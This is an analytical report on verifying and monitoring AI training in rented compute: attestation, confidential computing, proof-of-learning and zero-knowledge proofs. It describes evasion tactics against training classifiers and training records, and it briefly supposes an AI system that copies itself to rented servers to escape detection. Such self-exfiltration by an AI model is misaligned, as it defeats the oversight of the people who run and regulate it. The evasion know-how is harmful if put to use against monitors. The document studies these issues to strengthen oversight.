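Limiting what leaves a provider does little good if the provider cannot protect the records it keeps. Between April and July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes several ways the testers could see other customers' information.

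One provider gave each customer a monitoring dashboard meant to show only that customer's machines, but the dashboard retrieved its data with a key that could read every customer's records. With this key, the testers could see live GPU utilization, traffic between GPUs, project names, and how many requests customers' language models received. The customers included banks, telecommunications companies and a national intelligence agency. On another provider's network, misconfigured security keys let the testers see 532 machine names and connection points, some of which revealed other customers.

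Nanos and colleagues found the dashboard fault at only one provider, so we can't tell from this case how common it is. SemiAnalysis also rates these providers and sells research, and dramatic findings bring it attention. Still, the testers used only publicly known weaknesses, so an attacker could have found the same faults. They notified the providers, and either received written confirmation of a fix or verified the fix themselves.

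The records at risk were much like those a governance scheme would use. If a law required every AI cloud to store more detailed telemetry, the same kind of fault would expose more data. A compute threshold would reduce the number of customers affected, but it might still include less secure providers, because large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also rent from smaller AI clouds. Processing readings on the server and discarding them quickly is therefore especially important for providers with weak security.

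Access controls can limit the damage from mistakes. A separate key for each customer's records would have prevented one dashboard from reading everyone's data. Heim and colleagues note that providers typically audit which employees looked at customer data, when, and whether they were authorized. Providers could audit access to telemetry the same way. A provider that also develops AI models should keep the records away from its model developers and sales staff. These controls would hardly affect automatic detection, though fewer people might take longer to investigate a flagged workload.

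Nanos and colleagues consider it bad design if a provider's employees can get privileged access to a customer's logs without the customer's permission. But requiring permission each time would let a suspected customer block an investigation. Customers could instead give permission in advance, through a contract that specifies what the provider may read and under what conditions, and requires the provider to tell the customer afterwards.

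### When to delete the records

Once software has compared a detailed reading with the customer's declaration, the provider has little further use for the reading, but a thief, a competitor or a government could still find it valuable. Deleting readings promptly therefore reduces exposure a lot while weakening detection fairly little.

Deleting everything too soon could hide a long training run. If a provider erased its results every 30 days and kept nothing else, it could not add up a run that lasted 90. It can avoid this by keeping a running total of each customer's training hours. A provider might use a schedule like this one:

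| Record | When to delete it | What the provider gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Raw readings that match the declaration | Within minutes | Reanalysis with a better classifier |
| Raw readings from flagged windows | When the inquiry and any appeal end | Reexamination of a closed case |
| Results for individual windows | After 30 days | The exact dates of past training |
| Monthly totals of training hours | After two years | Evidence about older training runs |
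| Declarations and bills | When accounting and other legal duties end | Evidence about who had enough chips |

The times are only examples, and the third row involves the hardest choice. Hourly results would show a customer's launches and busy periods. A monthly total would hide most of that, but an investigator could not use it to match a suspected training run to a particular week.

An accident may happen long after the AI system involved was trained. Under this schedule, investigators could usually still find out which customers had enough chips and roughly how much training they did. They could not search old telemetry for training that a customer had disguised in a way nobody recognized at the time. A regulator that considered this a serious risk could require providers to keep a small random sample of raw readings for longer, under stricter access rules.

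A provider has to apply its retention periods to backups as well. It should also limit how long it keeps any customer recordings used to train its classifier, because engineers might otherwise keep them for years in case they need to retrain it.

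## Verifying workloads with on-chip attestation

When software on a server reduces telemetry to a single result, a customer who controls the server could replace that software with a version that always gives the same answer. The recipient needs evidence that the agreed software produced the result on a genuine chip. Attestation can supply much of that evidence. It is a signed statement by a chip about the hardware, firmware (the low-level code that operates a device) and software it is running, which an outsider can check.

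Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs can already produce attestation statements. Nvidia developed the feature so customers could use a cloud without having to trust the provider. Governance proposals include using it to check on customers as well.

### From a key in the chip to a checked report

Attestation works in five steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU. Software, firmware and the rest of the server cannot read it.
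2. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. It also measures the firmware, which means calculating a short code, or hash, that changes if anyone alters the firmware at all. The server's processor, made by Intel or AMD, measures the software that starts up in the customer's virtual machine.
3. The outsider, called the verifier, sends a random number that it has never used before.
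4. The GPU puts this number and its measurements into a report and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the measurements with reference values for approved versions.

The random number prevents an operator from reusing an old report. Without it, the operator could record a good report on Monday, install different software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again.

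Nvidia runs an online service that does the last step, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The service checks the GPU's report together with the evidence from the Intel or AMD processor. If everything matches, the customer can safely send the virtual machine secrets such as the key that decrypts the customer's model. This check usually happens once, at start-up, but in release notes from August 2025, Nvidia (2025) recommends repeating it regularly.

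A verifier learns from the attestation report which firmware and software the machine started with, but not what the software is being used for. If the measured software includes PyTorch, a popular library for building and running AI models, the verifier cannot tell whether the customer is doing training or inference, because PyTorch can be used for both. Nor can the verifier tell whether a laboratory is designing vaccines or toxins.

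The verifier could also require a measurement of the customer's own program, but a hash is meaningless to someone who has not read the code. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of these protections, notes that the evidence is only as useful as the verifier's ability to interpret it. Few developers would let outsiders read their training code, but the makers of a small monitoring program can publish theirs for anyone to inspect. Attestation is therefore better at showing that an agreed monitor is present than at showing what a secret workload does.

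### A monitor that releases one bit

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 GPUs and declares that it will use them only for inference. The customer, the provider and a regulator agree on a monitoring program and record its hash. The program runs in a protected area beside the workload, where neither the customer nor the provider can change it.

The monitor reads each GPU's nine counters once a second, and a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's labels each 30-second window as training or not, which makes 2,880 labels a day. At that classifier's measured error rates, a GPU that never trained would produce about 88 false flags a day, while one that trained all day would produce about 2,850 correct ones. A GPU would typically have to train for a little under two hours to exceed a threshold of 300 flags a day.

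When the day ends, the regulator sends the monitor a fresh random number. The monitor signs that number, the date and one of two verdicts, "above threshold" or "not above threshold", and then erases the readings. It signs with a key it created inside the protected area, and the attestation report links this key to the monitor's hash. The regulator can therefore tell that the verdict came from the agreed program without receiving any power readings.

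A single verdict carries one bit of information, which is far too little to describe a model. But the amount of information that leaves the server grows with the number of GPUs and the number of verdicts from each. Daily verdicts from all 1,000 GPUs would show how many the customer used for training each day, which a competitor could use to guess at launches. A verdict for every window would reveal when training started and stopped. The monitors could instead combine their results and release one verdict a day for the whole cluster.

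The program also has to account for missing readings, or a customer could switch it off while training. It could count each missing window as a flag. To let a customer dispute a verdict, it could encrypt and store the readings behind an "above threshold" result and give only the customer the key.

### Three conditions for trusting the verdict

Rahman and Tajdari would send signed telemetry to a verifier instead of releasing only a local verdict. Their three conditions apply to either design:

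- The monitor needs trusted readings, which it gets by a path that nobody can tamper with. Otherwise, anyone with enough control over the software could return false values.
- It needs an authenticated channel to the verifier. A key rooted in the hardware must sign what the monitor sends, and fresh random numbers must prevent anyone from replaying harmless readings from an earlier job.
- The monitor itself must be attested, including the classifier's weights and the code that calculates its features. Otherwise, an operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

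Trusted counter readings are hard to get from current products. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in the Nvidia white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that in confidential mode each GPU belongs to one virtual machine, and only that machine's driver can access it. A monitor in a separate protected area could not read the counters, so it would have to run inside the customer's own virtual machine. A customer with administrator rights could then stop it or feed it false values after the start-up check. The provider could offer a locked virtual machine without those rights, but many AI developers want to control their own software.

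A customer can also study a classifier that runs locally. In Rahman and Tajdari's most demanding test, the evader could examine the classifier. One tactic was to run a copy alongside the real one, train only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%, and switch to other work when it rose. Such tactics evaded the classifier up to 94% of the time. Retraining the classifier on some of these tactics gave only partial protection against the others.

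Encrypting the classifier's weights would make them harder to copy, but it would also prevent the customer from inspecting the whole monitor. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the weights secret and publish the code that controls what leaves the protected area. The customer could then confirm that only the verdict gets out, whatever the classifier does. The customer would still have to rely on someone else to test the classifier for false positives.

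### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A much more ambitious design would add a small dedicated computer to every AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, calls this computer a Guarantee Processor. It would monitor how a developer uses the chip and check whether that use complies with agreed rules. A sealed case would protect both from tampering.

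Like the one-bit monitor, the Guarantee Processor would run its checks locally and automatically, so the developer would not have to give auditors the details of its model. But it would have access to the workload's data as well as hardware readings. In the design Petrie and Aarne favor for the strongest guarantees, data entering and leaving the chip passes through the Guarantee Processor, perhaps in a modified network card. It could therefore check claims that power and temperature readings cannot verify, such as how many operations a particular training run used.

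This access also makes a failure more serious. An attacker who took over a Guarantee Processor might get the customer's weights and data, rather than just the nine counters that a more limited monitor can read. Petrie and Aarne want the system to be open source, so that outsiders can look for back doors, and to run only approved updates.

They aimed for deployment by 2027, before developers finished the next large data centers. Their own estimates make that unlikely for a version built into the main chip. They think adding the hardware to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that older chips might remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the chipmaker starts work. Parts added to existing chips could arrive sooner but would be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

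| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Signing key and secure start-up in the GPU | In Nvidia's products |
| Signed report on the GPU's firmware and settings | In Nvidia's products |
| Measured virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor | In products |
| GPU counters that the customer cannot falsify | Proposed |
| Monitor that releases only a signed verdict | Proposed |
| Guarantee Processor in a sealed case | Proposed |

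### How confidential computing hides a workload

Attestation is usually part of confidential computing, which keeps the machine's operator from reading the workload. In a confidential virtual machine, the server's processor encrypts the memory with keys the hypervisor never has. Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation.

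The GPU cannot read the encrypted memory directly either, so the virtual machine usually encrypts data for the GPU and places it in a shared area that the provider can see. The GPU copies the encrypted data into its own protected memory and decrypts it. Results go back the same way.

Most existing programs need little or no adjustment to run in confidential mode. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Stephen, Le et al., 2025) describes the transition as seamless for users, although Nvidia's release notes list several dozen programming functions that do not work in this mode.

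### Which readings remain in confidential mode

A provider that cannot read a workload also loses some of the evidence it could use to classify it. Nvidia told Chaudhuri and colleagues that telemetry should be off in confidential computing, but Nvidia's technical documentation is more specific about which readings this mode disables.

The GPU's performance counters are off in full confidential mode because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, someone could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. These are the program-level counters that WAVE uses. Data centers also have a separate management system for repairing and updating servers remotely. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks access to customers' data through this system and limits other access to what the white paper calls an "anonymous card health-only level of detail". A connection engineers use to debug chips is also off.

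Asad and Grunseid (2026) found further limits when measuring their own programs for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. To prevent leaks, Nvidia's software for tracing GPU programs disables itself, and its usual timer for GPU events gives unreliable results.

A developer mode turns the performance counters back on. A provider could not secretly use it on a customer who checks the attestation report, because the report shows when the mode is on, according to ACM Queue. Nvidia says that attestation fails in this mode.

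The documentation does not appear to require operators to disable all power, temperature and memory-use readings. Asad and Grunseid mention that a confidential GPU left in a faulty state showed 100% utilization and higher power draw, so some readings were still available. But the researchers controlled both the server and the virtual machine, so this does not show that a cloud provider could read the same values from outside.

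The provider still has its billing records and can record the size and timing of traffic between servers, as Jiang and colleagues did. Encryption hides the chip's calculations but not its power use, so the provider can also measure power from outside the GPU, as Gargiulo and Kulp did. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode left energy use unchanged or slightly lower, because the GPU sometimes waits longer for data. A provider might have to retrain its classifier to allow for that.

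Confidential computing reduces what a provider can classify. It rules out memory scanning, such as the scans Google uses to find cryptocurrency miners, and detailed counts of what each program does. A provider can probably still recognize a large training run that nobody has disguised, so confidential mode may not hide when a developer trains or roughly how large its runs are.

A provider that has lost access to the counters could recover some of the information if the customer agreed to run an attested monitor inside the customer's virtual machine. The customer would then decide whether any software-based monitoring takes place. A rule could require such a monitor above a certain cluster size, but the provider could not install it without the customer noticing.

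### A provider that sells its inability to look

Some customers will pay for a cloud provider that knows less about them. In October 2026, CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, announced a "Zero Trust AI Framework" meant to keep CoreWeave out of the customer's chain of trust. CoreWeave says that nine of the ten leading model providers use its cloud, so the framework could affect the developers who matter most to governance proposals.

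CoreWeave's framework has six parts. Customers encrypt their stored data with keys they control. CoreWeave's staff can access a customer's server only when the customer authorizes it for a particular purpose. Attestation lets a customer's systems check the infrastructure before releasing secrets. CoreWeave encrypts data that crosses its main network, and says it does not use customers' prompts, data, weights or outputs to improve its own models. The framework also includes confidential computing across processors, GPUs and the links between GPUs.

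Only confidential computing would prevent CoreWeave from reading a workload while it runs. CoreWeave says only that it "intends" to offer this, starting with some bare-metal servers. Network encryption mainly protects customers from someone tapping the line, since CoreWeave runs the network. CoreWeave's commitment not to train on customers' data is a promise about its own behavior, and the company says security should not depend on such promises.

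The announcement does not mention hardware telemetry. In December 2025, a partner praised CoreWeave's Mission Control software for its real-time insight into GPU performance and "distributed training behavior". Mission Control is meant to help customers' teams, but it shows that running a large AI cloud involves collecting detailed readings. A provider that gives up access to customers' content can therefore still know a lot about how they train their models.

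If a law required providers to inspect code or data, CoreWeave would have to abandon what it has begun to sell. The framework would be compatible with a law that required providers to count chip-hours and investigate very large clusters. CoreWeave could also use its attestation service to confirm that a customer had installed an agreed monitor, without seeing anything else the customer runs.

### How much confidential computing slows the work

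Customers will avoid confidential computing if it makes their work much slower. Three sets of measurements on Nvidia GPUs show very different slowdowns, largely because the hardware and software differed.

| Source | Hardware | Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Inference with two models | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Inference with one large model | 1.0% to 7.5% |
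| Asad and Grunseid | B200 server | Inference, well configured | About 1% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 server | Inference, poorly suited software or workload | 30% to 40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10% to 13% |

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single GPU. They sent ten requests a second to a 7-billion-parameter model and five a second to a 30-billion-parameter model. Running in confidential mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by 15.0% for the smaller model and 17.5% for the larger. The paper reports these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, confidential speed instead of the normal speed.

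Users would also notice the delay, since the average wait for the first token rose by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger one. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity for similar machines. They turned off Secure Boot, which checks software signatures when the machine starts, so they did not test a fully secured system.

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work with and without confidential mode on one server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor. They found that the GPU calculates just as fast in either mode, and that encrypted communication causes the slowdown in confidential mode. To run a model, the processor sends the GPU a long series of instructions, one for each small program. Sending each instruction took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode.

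A simulated step of text generation with about 181 of these instructions took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When the researchers recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a single instruction, confidential mode took only 1.04 times as long. This explains how inference can lose more than a third of its speed in one configuration and almost none in another. Training benefits less from this method because the GPUs constantly exchange results, which confidential mode encrypts.

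Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which appears to have a commercial interest in showing that the performance loss is small, and Nvidia certainly has one. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance in its headline, but its own table shows losses of as much as 7.5%. Both sources list their settings in detail, so others can repeat the tests.

At a slowdown of 10% to 13%, a 90-day training run would take about 9 to 13 days longer. No one in these studies trained a model across several servers, and frontier training needs thousands. Developers normally let GPUs in different servers exchange data without going through the main processors. In August 2025, Nvidia listed this method as incompatible with confidential mode. Petrie and Aarne think Nvidia may have to change how it blocks direct access to GPU memory before confidential computing can work efficiently across many servers.

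Confidential computing currently seems practical for running a chatbot but much less so for training a frontier model. This reduces the conflict with monitoring, because the largest training runs are the hardest to hide this way. The conflict will grow if Nvidia solves the networking problem.

### Physical attacks and who could make them

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published physical attacks on protections of this kind. Someone who can open a server may be able to attach equipment to its memory or power supply, then record data or disturb the chip at a critical moment. Petrie and Aarne describe a well-known example in which an attacker replaces a device's firmware and briefly changes the voltage just as the chip checks the firmware's signature. A chip without protection against this may accept the replacement. An attacker who extracted a signing key could forge reports for software that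 the machine never ran.

Nvidia aims to block basic physical attacks, such as a device inserted between the processor and the GPU to copy data, but Nertney and Mandakolathur put "sophisticated physical attacks" outside the system's scope. When several of the older Hopper GPUs work together in a protected virtual machine, the traffic between them is unencrypted, but Blackwell GPUs encrypt it.

These attacks require physical access to the hardware. The provider's technicians have it, and the building's owner, a repair company, or someone who handles the servers during shipping may have it too. A government could order the provider to grant it access. A customer who rents a server over the internet normally doesn't have physical access, and neither does a remote hacker.

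On rented hardware, attestation does more to provide evidence about the customer's workload than to protect the customer from the provider. A customer can't physically tamper with a monitor in someone else's data center, so a regulator that trusts the provider can rely heavily on the signed verdict. The customer has less assurance because the provider has physical access to the machine and might want to look inside it.

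The position is reversed when a developer owns its data center, because the regulator then depends on chips held by the company it is checking. Petrie and Aarne propose the sealed case for this situation. If inspectors only want to verify past work, a case that shows visible traces of tampering may be enough. If a developer has to guarantee what its chips will do in the future, Petrie and Aarne want the case to disable the chip permanently when someone breaks in. A false alarm could then destroy an expensive chip, so the sensors would have to be very reliable.

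### What the customer still has to trust

Nvidia is central to attestation because it puts the signing keys into the chips, signs the firmware, supplies the reference values and runs the online service that checks reports. A verifier can instead check reports on its own machine with a program from Nvidia, so Nvidia doesn't have to see every check, but the verifier still needs Nvidia's certificates and reference values. If Nvidia signed harmful firmware, by mistake or under a government order, a chip running it could pass the check. A foreign customer may see this as another form of the back-door problem.

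Separate keys protect the customer's content. In a well-designed system, the customer keeps the key to its model and releases it only after attestation succeeds. The GPU and the virtual machine create temporary keys for the data they exchange. The hypervisor cannot access these keys, and they disappear when the virtual machine shuts down. The customer itself has to verify the attestation, because the provider's administrator can switch confidential mode on and off, as Nvidia's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* describes.

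A customer also has to know who may change the monitor. Its developers will need to update the classifier as people find new ways to disguise training, but an update could also make the monitor release hourly power readings instead of one verdict. Attestation gives the customer some control over updates, because the customer can set its systems to release the model's key only if the monitor's hash is on a list of versions it has reviewed. A new version would then stop the workload until the customer approved it.

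The regulator would not want customers to block updates indefinitely. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update should take effect only after enough named parties have approved it, with different approvals for different kinds of change. A scheme could let the regulator update the classifier's weights on its own but require the customer's agreement before the monitor may read or release anything new. Petrie and Aarne also allow updates to the approval rules themselves, which need the strictest approval because otherwise one party could remove everyone else's veto and then expand the monitoring.

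A signed report may identify the chip that produced it. Because each GPU has its own key, a verifier who keeps the reports could recognize the same GPU months later. If a customer rents the same servers all year, the verifier could link all of that customer's verdicts into one history, even if they contained no name. Cryptographers have designed group signatures, which show that a genuine chip signed a message without revealing which one.

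If attestation reports were completely anonymous, a customer could have one idle GPU answer the challenges meant for a thousand busy ones, and the regulator could not tell. The provider already knows which GPUs each customer rents, so it could check every report itself, confirm that each GPU answered once, and send the regulator only the number of GPUs checked and the combined verdict. The regulator would have to trust the provider's count, but could test it by occasionally inspecting a random sample of the original reports.

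## Proving facts about training without handing over the model

A regulator can learn from a monitor's signed verdict that a customer trained for more than a certain number of hours, but not how much of that computation went into a particular model or whether the developer described the run accurately. To verify these facts, a checker needs evidence about the data, code and weights at each stage of training. The developer can keep a record of the run and let the checker repeat parts of it, or produce a mathematical proof that it did the computation correctly.

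### A record the developer cannot rewrite

The use of training records in AI governance goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit adapted proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues had published in 2021 to help developers show that a model is theirs. It works as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves the code and settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and regular copies of the weights, called checkpoints.
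2. The developer gives the checker a hash of each item. A hash reveals nothing useful about the item, but the developer can no longer swap in different weights or data without causing a mismatch.
3. The checker chooses some segments of the run at random. Each segment lies between two neighboring checkpoints.
4. The developer supplies the starting weights and the data for those segments, and the checker confirms that they match the hashes.
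5. The checker repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The two results rarely match exactly because chips introduce tiny random differences, so the checker accepts a small gap. *SciCheck* (2026) measures this gap relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

A developer that knew which segments the checker would choose could fake the rest. *SciCheck* therefore picks the segments using a number that does not exist until the developer has submitted its hashes, such as the hash of the next block in a public ledger. Once the segments are picked, the developer can delete the other checkpoints, each of which takes up roughly a terabyte for a 70-billion-weight model.

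### The chance of catching a false record

If a share *f* of the segments is false and the checker re-runs *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 5% of segments false and 60 checks, it is about 95%. This chance hardly depends on the length of the run, so for a run of 10,000 segments, the same 60 checks take only 0.6% of the original computation.

Smaller frauds are much harder to catch. If only 1% of the segments are false, 60 checks find one about 45% of the time, and the checker would need about 300 checks to reach 95%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that joins pieces of different training runs and presents them as one, so that only the segments at the joins are false. With a single join among 10,000 segments, 60 checks would find it 0.6% of the time.

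A checker can look for such joins by running less compute-intensive tests on every segment. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) suggests looking for unusual jumps in the weights or in the model's error. Baker and colleagues add that a model should have memorized its most recent training data better than other data.

The formula also assumes that re-running a false segment exposes it. A dishonest developer could write a "training" program that copies prepared weights out of the data, and a checker who re-ran it would get the same weights. Baker and colleagues would therefore check that the code has the structure of real training and require the developer to choose the starting weights and data order in a verifiably random way. In some reinforcement learning, the model generates its own data as it trains, so nobody can fix the order in advance.

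Shavit acknowledges that researchers had already fooled the original proof-of-learning method, and leaves a provably secure version to future work. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still describe the available tests as heuristic. The 95% figure is therefore the chance of selecting a false segment, and the chance of catching a skilled cheat may be lower.

### Checking the record exposes the model

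*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an earlier proposal for re-running parts of training, notes that the developer may need to disclose only a small part of its data. But sampling protects the weights much less than the data, because every checkpoint is a complete copy of the model at that point in training. By the same formula, 60 random segments have about a 95% chance of including at least one from the last 5% of the run. The checker would then have a nearly finished model and the code that trained it, which is far more than any telemetry in the monitoring proposals would reveal.

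Re-running inference creates a problem for users too. The checker needs the original prompts, so the company has to store what people typed.

Shavit's answer is a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer brings its files to the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and reports only whether the record passed.

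In the facility Baker and colleagues describe, the checker would supply, guard and operate the computers, so that the developer could not rig the result. The developer would control what leaves. Its guards would manage an outer room around the computers, which may need metal shielding to block radio signals. They would also watch the operators' screens and make sure that nobody carries out a storage device. Someone could still bribe a guard, but developers already run that risk in their own data centers.

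The facility could be fairly small. In Heim and colleagues' example, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 60,000 H100 chips 90 days. Re-running 0.6% of it would take 1,000 of those chips about a month.

Choosing the chips is harder. A checker gets the closest match by using the same kind of chip as the developer, and Shavit suggests a separate cluster for each kind. But if the checker is a rival government, it may suspect that the chip's maker has built in a hidden way to falsify results. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could convert its code to run on chips the checker trusts, though the results would then match less closely. They list building such clusters among the remaining tasks.

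*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a cheaper arrangement for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. The customer re-runs parts of the fine-tuning under confidential computing, which keeps the company's weights hidden. This may be good enough for a commercial dispute. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break today's hardware protections, so it would be a weak basis for an agreement between rival states.

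### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for the checker to handle the weights at all. The developer proves that it carried out a calculation correctly, and the checker learns nothing about the secret numbers in it. In simplified form:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them, much as a hash does.
2. Software rewrites the calculation as a long list of simple equations, each covering a step such as one multiplication.
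3. The software encodes all the intermediate results in a polynomial, a formula like 3*x*² + 2*x* + 5 but far longer. A wrong result anywhere produces a different polynomial.
4. The checker picks a random value of *x* and tests the polynomial there.
5. The software mixes in random numbers, so the answers the checker sees reveal nothing about the weights.

One test can cover the whole calculation because two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million values of *x*. If the checker chooses at random from 10¹⁸ values, a false calculation has at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing. A proof of the whole run would almost certainly expose a single false segment, which a checker who re-runs random segments could easily miss.

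The proof still reveals some things about the model. In the system that *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes, the checker has to know the model's architecture, which may itself be a trade secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to hide the architecture as well, but that part is unfinished.

### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof usually takes less than a second, but producing one is slow because it involves so many equations. Wang (2026) notes in *NanoZK* that a single pass through GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, becomes more than a billion equations if the software treats it as one unit. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving GPT-2 Large's computation for 16 tokens took almost nine minutes on ordinary processors. That model has about 774 million weights.

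Systems that use GPUs are much faster. *DiFR* (2025) reports that the 2024 system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model, and repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. That estimate is probably far too high, because it assumes a separate proof for every token. *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's proving time for the same model as 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token, which implies that the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens.

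*Sable*'s own system takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight per token on a 32-billion-weight model, partly because it uses a faster GPU. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about 15 to 24 seconds. It does not yet hide the weights, but a competing system, FlashProve, does and takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per weight per token, counting only the weights the model uses for each token.

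Some methods need less computation but prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) replaces a proof that took zkLLM 388 seconds with a spot check that takes milliseconds, but the check has to reveal some of the weights.

Proving training is harder, because each step adds a backward pass and an update to the weights. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation by proving only a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

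Liang and colleagues' method proves a model's test results instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to a finished model, the checker then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. This could show whether a model exceeds a limit on some dangerous ability, but not how much compute its training used or what data it learned from.

| Source | Model | What it proves | Proving time |
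|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 774 million weights | Inference, 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| *DiFR*, on zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | Inference, about 2,000 tokens | 803 seconds |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Inference, 1,000 tokens; weights not hidden | About 15 to 24 seconds (calculated) |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | Main operations of a test, 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
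| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Small set of added weights | One fine-tuning step, 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues, on Kaizen | VGG-11 | One full training step | About 15 minutes |

No one has proved a training run anywhere near frontier scale, but FlashProve's speed allows a rough estimate of how long it would take. A run of 10²⁶ operations processes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ combinations of weight and token. Proving the forward passes would take about 9 × 10¹² GPU-seconds. If proving the backward passes takes twice as long as proving the forward passes, as is the case for running them, the 60,000 chips that trained the model in 90 days would need about 15 years to prove the whole run.

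The developer could instead prove only 60 random segments out of 10,000. That would occupy the whole cluster for about a month, whereas re-running those segments would take half a day. Proving them avoids the need for a trusted facility, but few developers would give up the extra month of cluster time for that today. If proofs took a tenth of the computation, the extra time would shrink to about three days, which might be acceptable for a rule that covered only a few runs a year.

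Most of these systems prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, but real models use rounded decimals. This mismatch could be as serious a problem as the cost. Song warns that the two versions can diverge on long texts, leaving an honest company unable to prove what its model produced. Training would probably make this worse, because each step builds on the rounding errors of the last. Song's system checks random samples of the real calculation, but by default it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation.

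### Runs that nobody declares

Both methods test a record that the developer has chosen to submit. A developer could pass every check on one run while training a second model on other chips. An intruder using a stolen account, or an AI system that had copied itself to rented servers, would submit no record. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish checking that declared work was described accurately from checking for undeclared work. The second task requires some form of monitoring.

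Shavit's scheme includes its own monitoring for this reason. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip's firmware would save a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that matches each hash. A secret run would leave hashes with no matching record. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide. The plan also needs new firmware and a register of who owns each chip. Because the firmware cannot reliably distinguish AI training from work such as climate modeling, some chips would have to be exempt.

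More simply, a cloud provider can use its billing records to compare the chip-hours a customer used with the work the customer has proved. In the example of 60,000 chips for 90 days, the customer uses about 130 million chip-hours. Shavit puts the peak speed of an H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 30% utilization, a proved run of 7 × 10²⁵ operations would account for half of those hours and leave about 65 million unexplained, enough for a second run of the same size.

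The customer might reply that its software was inefficient and achieved only 15% utilization, in which case the declared run used all the hours. Baker and colleagues report that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, so the provider could not dismiss this explanation from the bill alone. It could check whether the chips' power readings fit the declared run. A dishonest customer might also pad its record with useless calculations to account for the missing hours, which is another reason to examine the code.

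*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording hashes of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. A trusted facility can later replay the declared work and check whether it produces the same traffic. This does not directly stop a secret training run, but it makes it harder for the developer to move the resulting model out of the cluster.

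## Deciding how much monitoring is worth its cost

A provider that reads its customers' hardware counters also has their bills, so the benefit of the counters is only the additional hidden training they help it find. Suppose a provider could find 60% of hidden training runs by comparing bills with customers' declarations, and 80% by also using counters. The counters would then add 20 percentage points, even if a classifier using them recognized 99% of training in a laboratory. The provider has to weigh that gain against everything the counters newly expose about its customers.

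### What each level adds

In the table below, coarse readings are averages over an hour or more, and frequent readings come about once a second.

| Level | Question it can answer | Detection value | What it exposes | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records only | Who had enough chips for a very large run? | High for finding candidates; cannot separate training from inference | Size and growth of a customer's business | All customers, already |
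| Coarse utilization and power | Were the chips busy? | Plausible for testing claims that chips were idle | Launches, busy periods, working habits | Businesses, and people who rent alone |
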